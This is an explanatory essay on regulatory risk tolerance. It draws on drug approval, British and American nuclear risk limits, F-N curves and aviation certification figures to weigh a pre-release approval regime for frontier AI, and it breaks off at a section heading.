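# Regulatory risk tolerance and the case for approving frontier AI before release

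## What approval regimes and risk limits are

An approval regime forbids a company from selling a product, and sometimes from building it, until a regulator has accepted evidence that the product is safe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies such a rule to medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies one to aircraft designs. Nuclear power stations also need a licence before they may run. Since 2023, some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have called for the most capable AI models to be treated the same way. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for an AI approval regime modelled on the FAA's, notes that they include the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

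An approval regime needs some view of how safe is safe enough. Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that a regulator will accept from an activity. Only some regulators state theirs as a number. Approval and a stated tolerance often go together, but a regulator can have either one alone. It can set a strict limit and enforce it with fines after the fact, or require approval and decide each case without a numerical limit.

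### The three parts of an approval regime

American drug law illustrates the parts of an approval regime. The section of the U.S. Code titled *New drugs* first prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. It then lists what the applicant must submit, including full reports of the studies into whether the drug is safe and effective, its composition, the methods of manufacture and the proposed label. Within a set period, the agency must either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing on whether it can be approved.

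The prohibition on sale sets the default outcome, which is whether the product stays blocked or the company may release it if the regulator does not decide in time. This default can determine the outcome of most cases when the regulator has a small staff and a long queue.

The duty to hand over studies determines whether the maker must prove that a product is safe or the regulator must prove that it is unsafe. This burden of proof matters most when little is known about the product. If there are few tests and their results are unclear, the product can be sold only if the burden is on the regulator.

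Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, model a regulator who decides using experiments whose results it can see, that do not favour approval or rejection, and whose outcomes nobody can predict. Without evidence close to this standard, a regulator would have little to go on except the maker's reputation. In several industries, the maker presents its evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

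A regulator with this power can mistakenly approve a harmful product (a false approval) or block or delay a product whose benefits exceed its harms (a false rejection).

### Other ways to control a dangerous product

Most products never go through an approval regime. Lawmakers have at least four other tools, and the main difference is what must happen before the first sale.

| Form of control | Before sale | After sale | Example |
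|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regime | The maker submits evidence and waits for the regulator's decision | The regulator monitors the product and may withdraw it | New drugs |
| Self-certification with recall | The maker declares that the product meets published standards, then sells it | The regulator can order a recall | Cars in the United States |
| Liability after harm | Nothing | Victims sue and try to show that the product caused the harm | A defective ladder |
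| Disclosure rules | The maker publishes certain facts about the product | The state punishes missing or false statements | California's 2025 law on AI models, SB 53 |
| Licensing of persons | A practitioner proves competence; nobody reviews each piece of work | The licensing body can suspend the practitioner | Physicians |

These forms combine easily. An airliner needs both a certified design and a licensed pilot. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, points out in its study of what the FDA could teach AI regulators that drug companies remain liable for injuries after the FDA has approved a drug. The FDA can also seek a recall, but it has considerably less power over a company once the drug is on the market, because the company no longer needs its approval.

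By contrast, the institute found that US regulators mostly stepped in on AI after harm had happened, and often only because a journalist, an outside researcher or a whistleblower had exposed it. That leaves the hardest work to people with few resources and favours victims who can attract attention, and action tends to come late. These are weaknesses of enforcement after harm, but they do not show that approval would cure all of them, and better-funded inspectors would also help.

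In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ranks regulatory measures from mildest to strictest: guidance, codes of practice, prescriptive law, and then notification and licensing systems. HSE moves to stricter measures when milder ones don't convince the public that the danger is under control. Outright bans are stricter still, and HSE reports few cases in which it needed one.

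### Two drug disasters

In 1937 the United States had no approval regime for medicines. The 1906 law regulated what sellers claimed about their products but did not require anyone to test a new drug for safety.

That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely against streptococcal infections as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), written for the FDA's magazine, recounts what followed. The American Medical Association learned of deaths in October, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field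 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Inspectors went through sales slips (20,000 at one establishment) and recovered one bottle from a patient's grave.

The searchers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA could seize the product as misbranded because the name "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the liquid contained no alcohol. If Massengill had sold it as a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

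A bill to replace the 1906 law had sat in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The elixir is an easy case for that rule, because a cheap test would have given a clear answer and the law didn't require one. Ballentine observed that a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

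Under the 1938 Act, however, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The maker carried the burden of proof, but the default still favoured release. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) lists the 60-day rule among the law's serious shortcomings.

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. She refused to approve it and kept asking for scientifically reliable evidence, while the company kept sending material and pressuring her. About a year later, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies. Kelsey did not need to discover that link to keep thalidomide off the market, because the burden of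 proof was on the company and she only had to find its evidence inadequate.

Her refusal blocked sales of thalidomide but did not keep it out of the country. Without the FDA's knowledge, the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians, and 17 deformed infants were born in the United States. In 1962 Congress closed several gaps in the law. Makers now had to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve a new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object.

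Most of this history comes from the FDA, which has an interest in presenting it favorably. The facts of the two disasters are solid, but the agency's accounts leave out the patients who might have done better had a useful drug reached them sooner. Disasters of false approval tend to produce new laws, while patients harmed by a delay seldom learn of it.

### Risk limits, and two ways of counting deaths

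The drug statute requires evidence of safety but sets no numerical threshold for it. Other regulators set risk limits. A risk limit is the stated maximum probability of a given harm, per year, per flight hour or per some other unit, that a regulator will accept from an activity.

HSE has published a risk limit for large industrial sites. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is higher than one in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a dispute over the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not from a theory of value. After improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a benchmark, but warned that it applies directly only to major industrial installations.

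HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they will take it more or less as it is. HSE also held that experts should not make the final judgement alone, because the people who bear the risk are entitled to a say. Setting a risk limit therefore requires a political decision as well as an engineering estimate, however good the estimate is.

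Limits also differ in whether they apply to individual or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly probability that it causes a single event that kills many people. Two activities can pose the same level of one type of risk but very different levels of the other.

Two industries can pose the same risk to each person but differ in their risk of killing many people at once. Suppose both operate near the same million people. The first kills about one person a year, in separate incidents, and will practically never kill 1,000 in one event. The second kills nobody in almost every year, but each year it has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one a year for both. If chance alone decides who dies, each person's yearly risk is also the same, at one in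 a million (for the second industry, 1/1,000 × 1,000/1,000,000).

A regulator may have reason to worry more about the second industry. HSE observed that people take one event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of deaths spread out, and it gave reasons beyond dread. A large accident disrupts a whole district, destroys plant and land, spreads fear, and raises questions of public accountability that smaller accidents do not. On that reasoning, people give a large accident more weight at least partly because it does more harm. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and who thinks the wider damage is small, has no reason to treat the two industries differently.

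The two industries also differ in how much evidence they give a regulator. After fifty years, the first will have caused about fifty deaths that a regulator can study. There is about a 95 percent chance that the second will have caused none, and a clean record would be about as likely if the true risk were ten times lower.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop behind the frontier without changing. Salvador uses the term this way, for any generally capable model whose performance is near the state of the art. A statute needs a threshold that companies can check for themselves, so California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a threshold becomes outdated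 as developers learn to get more ability out of less computation, and SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law reached about five to eight companies.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It is a disclosure law and creates no approval regime, but its definition of catastrophe is a useful reference point. In the text that AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.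 The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that a model merely repeats from other public sources, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that involves other software and to which the model did not materially contribute. The single-incident condition excludes much more, and makes this a definition of societal risk. If a model's bad medical advice killed a thousand people in unconnected cases, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

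California has not set a risk limit. The number of casualties in SB 53 is close to the number in HSE's criterion for industrial sites, but HSE also specified a frequency, while California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". AI policy has mostly relied on capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. It does not specify how small the remaining chance of disaster must be.

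The figures in SB 53 also set a minimum for catastrophic harm but no maximum. The term generally covers mass deaths or very large damage from one event or chain of events, and some of the feared outcomes are far larger than an industrial accident. Salvador cites a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading American AI companies signed it. If a regulator took HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for an event that kills 50 people and lowered it in proportion as the death toll rose, the limit for an event that killed 50 million would be one in five billion a year. HSE did not propose this extension, and the calculation only illustrates how quickly a modest-looking tolerance becomes an extreme one.

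A limit that strict would not settle who should check a model against it, or when. A legislature that wanted to keep the chance of mass death extremely low could require approval before release, but it could also impose very heavy liability, station inspectors inside the companies or ban some models outright. An approval regime in 1937 would probably have stopped the elixir, because a cheap test could expose the poison. By 1960 such a regime existed, and it kept thalidomide off the American market because a regulator could tell weak evidence from strong. Does a very low tolerance for large harm justify an approval regime by itself, or only when conditions like these also hold?

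## How nuclear regulators put numbers on tolerable risk

In the 1980s, Britain's HSE wrote a scheme for judging whether the risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. It later extended the approach to other major industrial hazards, though not always with the same limits. The tolerability of risk is still central to the framework of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors. American regulators adopted their own numbers in 1986. Regulators in both countries had to decide how rare a very large accident must be before a company may run the plant that could cause it.

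### Three bands, and a duty to do better

HSE starts from individual risk and sorts activities into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
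| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because the risk is imposed on them. The lower threshold of one in a million is tiny compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about one in a hundred a year over a lifetime.

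HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it set them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries stay far below them. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 farming and forestry workers were killed at work.

So most hazardous work falls in the middle band, where the operator has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major accidents, treats a risk in this band as tolerable only if the operator does this. A company whose estimate comes out just under 1 in 10,000 still has to show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further.

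"Reasonably" here means weighing cost against benefit, deliberately favouring safety. An operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. For such comparisons, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, and preventing a death from cancer at twice that. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and HSE insists that it is not the worth of a life.

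Suppose a new valve would halve a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000 for each of 1,000 people over 20 years. It would prevent half a death on average, which is worth £500,000 before discounting. At a price of £600,000, the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the ALARP test the operator would probably still have to buy it, since £600,000 is not grossly more than £500,000. HSE sets no fixed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and says that how far the cost must exceed the benefit has to be argued from the circumstances of each case. The operator's ability to afford the measure is not a factor.

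Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic, because they start from established good practice and assume that whoever adopted it weighed cost against risk correctly. HSE notes that this approach often fails for new or poorly studied hazards, because no good practice exists yet.

HSE uses bands rather than a simpler single rule because it found fault with each of the obvious candidates. A fixed limit for everyone pushes assessors toward largely unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis sets no ceiling on risk. Requiring the best available technology would mean furniture makers had to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The bands combine all three approaches, with a fixed limit at the top, cost-benefit reasoning below it, and good technology throughout.

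Public opinion can also override the numbers. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historic death rate in such activities was low, and government normally reserves licensing for work that could endanger large numbers of people. But public consultation favoured licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, and the licensing rules took effect in 1996. HSE describes its figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. Industry sometimes treats them as rigid, according to the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

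### The American safety goals

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but has never defined the phrase. For the first two decades, nobody could calculate the chance of a reactor accident, so regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required each plant to be able to cope with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concedes in its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, that this method never directly addressed how safe was safe enough. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two inquiries told the NRC to state its safety philosophy, and in 1980 its expert advisory committee drafted numerical goals.

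The final policy, in 1986, contained two numbers:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

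These are fractions of ordinary death rates, so they change as those rates change. For example, in British figures that HSE published in 2001, accidents and other external causes killed about 1 person in 4,000 each year, and cancer killed about 1 in 390. A thousandth of each is 1 in 4 million and 1 in 390,000. Both are far stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public and fairly close to the level below which HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable.

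The comparison makes the American standard look stricter than it is, though, because the American figure is a goal. An operator gets a licence by complying with the NRC's regulations, and the agency uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are adequate as a whole. In 1990 the commissioners went further and ruled out numerical risk objectives as licensing requirements because the estimates were too uncertain, even though the NRC's numbers are perhaps the most developed of any regulator's in any industry.

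The goals also have a gap, because neither number limits societal risk. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer figure limits only individual risk, since it takes no account of how many people live nearby. The same 0.1 percent limit applies whether a reactor is beside a village or a city. The policy states its goal for society as a whole only in words. The risk should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The policy has no goal for contaminated land.

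Applying the health goals directly requires estimates of weather, evacuation and radiation doses for every kind of accident, so the NRC works mostly with figures that describe the plant alone. The chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. If the core is damaged, the chance that the containment building fails should be no more than 1 in 10. Together these limits allow a serious release about once in 100,000 years of operation.

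The 1986 policy had suggested a stricter figure of 1 in a million for any "large release" of radioactive material. The staff spent years trying to define "large", but found that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. In 1993 the commission let them stop. (Later guidance uses a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate, at about 1 in 100,000.) The advisory committee had warned for years that a stand-in for the health goals could become "a de facto new policy". One in a million is easy to choose because it is a round number, but here it would have tightened the policy perhaps a thousandfold without anyone having argued for that.

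### Predicting meltdowns, and counting them

Figures like 1 in 10,000 come from probabilistic risk assessment, which American analysts first used in a full study of reactor safety in 1975. Under the older "deterministic" approach, as NRC (1995) described it, regulators consider a set of challenges to safety and work out how the plant should handle each. A probabilistic assessment also estimates how likely each challenge is and what would happen if the safeguards failed.

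The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, such as the loss of power from the grid, and estimates the frequency of each from operating records. For each event, the analyst traces the possible sequences of safeguards working or failing, and estimates the probability of each outcome from the failure rates of the safeguards' pumps, valves and switches. Multiplying the event's frequency by the probabilities along a sequence gives the frequency of that sequence. Adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in a damaged core gives the core-damage frequency. In further stages, the analyst estimates how much radioactive material escapes and whom it harms.

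Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power once in 200,000 years. Now suppose that one grid failure in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The plant then loses all power about once in 18,000 years, so overlooking the flood made the first estimate of the risk eleven times too low. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami flooded generators that were supposed to back each other up.

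In 1987 the advisory committee listed the method's weaknesses: poor data, doubts about whether the data applied, physical processes that nobody fully understood, and analyses that were bound to be incomplete. The assessments also described a plant's design much better than how its staff ran it. The safety goals leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its probability.

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, long enough for a rough check of the meltdown rate. Five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark of one per 10,000. Counting small prototypes such as Fermi 1, which partly melted near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

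However, one tsunami caused all three of the Japanese meltdowns, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident. That makes three accidents in total, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. If the true rate were one per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two accidents by now, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the record is consistent with that rate. If the rate were one per 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 1 in 900, so the record counts heavily against any claim that the world's reactors, taken together, ran at that rate.

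Defenders of the lower estimates reply that Chernobyl's design could not have got a licence in the West, and that operators everywhere made improvements after each accident. Both points are true, and today's plants are probably safer than the historical average. But people could say the same after any accident, and before Fukushima in 2011 few would have excluded Japanese reactors from the count.

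The check is also imprecise, because half a century of operating history can barely distinguish a frequency of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000. It can't yet test a release frequency of one in a million, let alone the one in a billion per flight hour that aviation regulators use for some failures.

### Where a tolerable number comes from

A risk assessment can estimate how large a risk is, but not how large a risk is acceptable. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to answer the second question. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, he argued that society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and harm "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". An analyst could therefore find out what risks people were willing to put up with, he reasoned, by comparing the death rates of existing activities with their economic benefits.

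Starr reported three patterns. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposed them. They seemed to use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

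Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their wages and found a third-power relation. Most of a wage pays for the work rather than the danger, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as basic pay, and the relation became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities as a whole, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For imposed risks it was about six, after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. That left three data points, far too few to support a law. The fitted lines for voluntary and imposed risks also crossed, so they were not separated by a constant factor of 1,000.

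The benefits were just as soft. Starr credited electricity with about $1,000 a year per American by asking how much national income would vanish without it. The sales of the industry suggested something nearer $100. Otway and Cohen didn't say that either number was right, only that equally reasonable assumptions moved the points a long way. (They also noted that Starr had hedged the results properly, and that other people were quoting them without the hedges.)

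A deeper problem with Starr's method is that people may live with a risk without accepting it. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to state how much risk would be acceptable. The respondents generally considered current risks too high, and the risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits. If that is right, existing death rates don't show what people find acceptable. Starr was partly right, because the levels of risk the respondents called acceptable did rise with benefit. Other qualities of the hazard also helped to predict how much risk they would allow.

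Survey respondents can ask for less risk without giving anything up in return, and a sample of 76 members of one organisation does not represent the public. Still, Starr's approach seems a worse fit for rare disasters. Trial and error reveals a society's preferences only if the errors are frequent enough to notice and small enough to correct, so a society that has never had a particular catastrophe has not shown that it accepts the chance of one.

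In cost-benefit analysis, regulators instead judge whether the next safety measure is worth its price. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem of dose to one person). An industry group had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's guideline equaled $10 million per life saved. The advisory committee had suggested $1 million for each delayed cancer death and $5 million for each early death. These figures differ by up to a factor of ten, though they all came from people who knew the subject well, and cost-benefit analysis can't be used to choose among them because it needs one of them as an input.

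Engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, were unusually open about how much risk limits depend on policy choices. For accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, they offered regulators two limits on the number of eventual cancer deaths, 100 under a "balanced" policy and 0.1 under an "emphasized" one. The limits differed by a factor of a thousand even though the engineering behind them was the same.

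### Curves for accidents that kill many people

Regulators who want to limit societal risk use a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes how to construct one from a list of every possible accident, with its frequency and number of deaths. For each N, F is the sum of the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. If a plant could kill one person once in 100 years, ten people once in 1,000 years and 100 people once in 10,000 years, the curve is at 0.0111 per year for one or more deaths, 0.0011 for ten or more and 0.0001 for 100 or more. Both axes are logarithmic so that the curve can show a wide range of frequencies and death tolls.

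The regulator then draws a limit line, and the plant's curve should stay below it. As TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, explains, the line needs a base point, a slope and possibly a cut-off. In symbols:

F(N) = C / N^α

C is the frequency allowed for one or more deaths, and α sets the steepness. On the logarithmic plot, the line has a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, which *Flood risk evaluation*, a course text, calls risk neutral. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times rarer, which expresses an aversion to large accidents that is more than proportional to the deaths.

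HSE's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year fixes one point on such a line but not its slope. With a neutral slope of −1, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, so the limit is 0.01/N a year. With a slope of −2, C is 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/N² a year.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
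| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The bottom row extrapolates HSE's judgement about 50 deaths near one industrial site to 20,000 times as many deaths, far outside the range that regulators use. HSE warned that its criterion might not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The row depends on an assumed slope, and no regulator has adopted it. Changing the slope from −1 to −2 lowers the limit for a million deaths by a factor of 20,000, and HSE's single point does not determine which slope to use. This matters for frontier AI because some proposals for managing its risks adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes.

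The limit also applies to each site separately. A country with 100 sites, each at HSE's limit, would average about one accident with 50 or more deaths every 50 years. Applying the figure to another technology requires deciding whether a "site" is a product, a company or a whole industry, and that choice alone can change the total risk allowed by orders of magnitude.

Regulators have chosen very different slopes. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. With HSE's anchor, that exponent would put the limit for a million deaths at about 1 in 700 million. The NRC's final goals had no such term. The Dutch criterion for hazardous industrial sites, which began with filling stations for liquefied gas, is 0.001/N² a year. At 50 deaths it allows 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter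 than the British figure. A thesis on safety regulation, *How safe is safe enough?*, observes that Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences leave out this aversion and give each death the same weight, although a flood can kill far more people than an accident at a filling station.

Evans and Verlander, whose criticism the note by Evans and Høj takes up, argue that limit lines of any slope lead to inconsistent decisions. They argue that regulators should instead minimise average harm, with extra weight for large accidents if they want it. Suppose the limit is the neutral line, 0.01/N, and one plant has a single possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 10,000. This plant fails because it crosses the line at 100 deaths, though it averages only 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant that runs just under the line at every size up to 100 deaths passes,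 with an average of about 0.05 deaths a year. The rejected plant has about a fifth of the expected deaths of the approved one, and almost the same chance of the worst accident.

That objection is sound if the line is used as a mechanical test. It is weaker if the line is used as a warning that an accident of a certain size is too likely, which is closer to how HSE uses it. HSE also holds that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Someone who takes that view of a million deaths would ask whether the activity should go ahead instead of calculating a limit.

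### What strict licensing cost

A strict limit on nuclear risk can cause deaths as well as raise costs. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that air pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant for the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. If expensive rules lead a utility to burn coal instead, the extra deaths result from a false rejection, and nuclear statistics don't include them.

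American nuclear construction became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, while the NRC was adding requirements to plants that were already half built. Preparing an application is also expensive, and a company has to find the money before it can sell anything. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million and two million hours of labour on the material for its first design certification, which took effect in 2023.

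Researchers disagree about how much of the total cost increase was due to regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as labour supervision. They found that containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of it. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia also suggest that regulation explains only part of the increase. The NRC licensed them in 2012, and they started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate, so most of the overrun came after approval.

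Critics of the NRC can fairly answer that regulation continues after a licence is issued. Inspections, paperwork and formal amendments go on through construction and appear in the accounts as supervision and slow work, so it is probably impossible to put an exact percentage on regulation's share of the cost. International comparisons help a little. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found much milder cost increases in many other countries, and falling costs in some, although those countries also require approval before operation. The more likely causes of the American increases are requirements that changed during construction, and designs and builders that changed from plant to plant.

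The NRC's record on avoiding excessive strictness is mixed. Its 1990 review of a sample of plants found that they did better than the health goals required, which, the commissioners said, "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". Under a rule already in place, the agency can require changes to an existing plant beyond what adequate protection requires only if they would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. This protects operators from unjustified new requirements, but it does not remove old ones that are no longer justified.

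American policy has since shifted toward faster approval. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy, and the agency rewrote its mission statement to match in January 2025. That May, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The order called for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months. It also directed the agency to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, as well as the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which is the American counterpart of ALARP.

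If the NRC misses the 18-month deadline, the order limits the fees it may collect from the applicant, but the applicant still can't build without a licence.

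## How aviation turns an accident rate into requirements for each system

Nuclear regulators had to estimate how often large reactors would melt down before any had done so, but aviation regulators could start from a record of crashes. In the 1960s, while Britain and France were developing the supersonic airliner Concorde, the British aviation authority used that record to work out how reliable an airliner's systems had to be. This work led to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which the FAA and its European counterpart still use.

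### From one in a million to one in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance for companies seeking approval, reports that the British authority put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours. The authority roughly estimated that the design of the aircraft's systems (controls, hydraulics, electrical power and so on) caused a tenth of these accidents, and concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

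At first this limit applied to all catastrophic system failures added together. While certifying Concorde, the authority found that analysing every hazard to check the total was onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

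Only the first of these numbers is close to an observation. The tenth was a rough estimate, and the authority assumed the hundred to avoid a long calculation. If an aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, its combined risk would be three times the original total, and it would still pass.

The limit also permits more accidents than it seems to. The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a successful model sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A type of failure at the limit would then cause 0.3 accidents on average, so it would probably never happen. But a hundred types of failure at the limit would together cause an average of 30 accidents. The approach works only if most types of failure are much rarer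 than the limit allows.

The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 but does not treat them as accident-rate goals. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record in service. That is a better argument than the derivation, but it applies only to aircraft like those in the record. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that European regulators plan to use the same one-in-a-billion figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. Those aircraft have no comparable accident history, and nobody knows yet whether 100 is a sensible estimate of the number of ways they could fail catastrophically.

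### Severity classes

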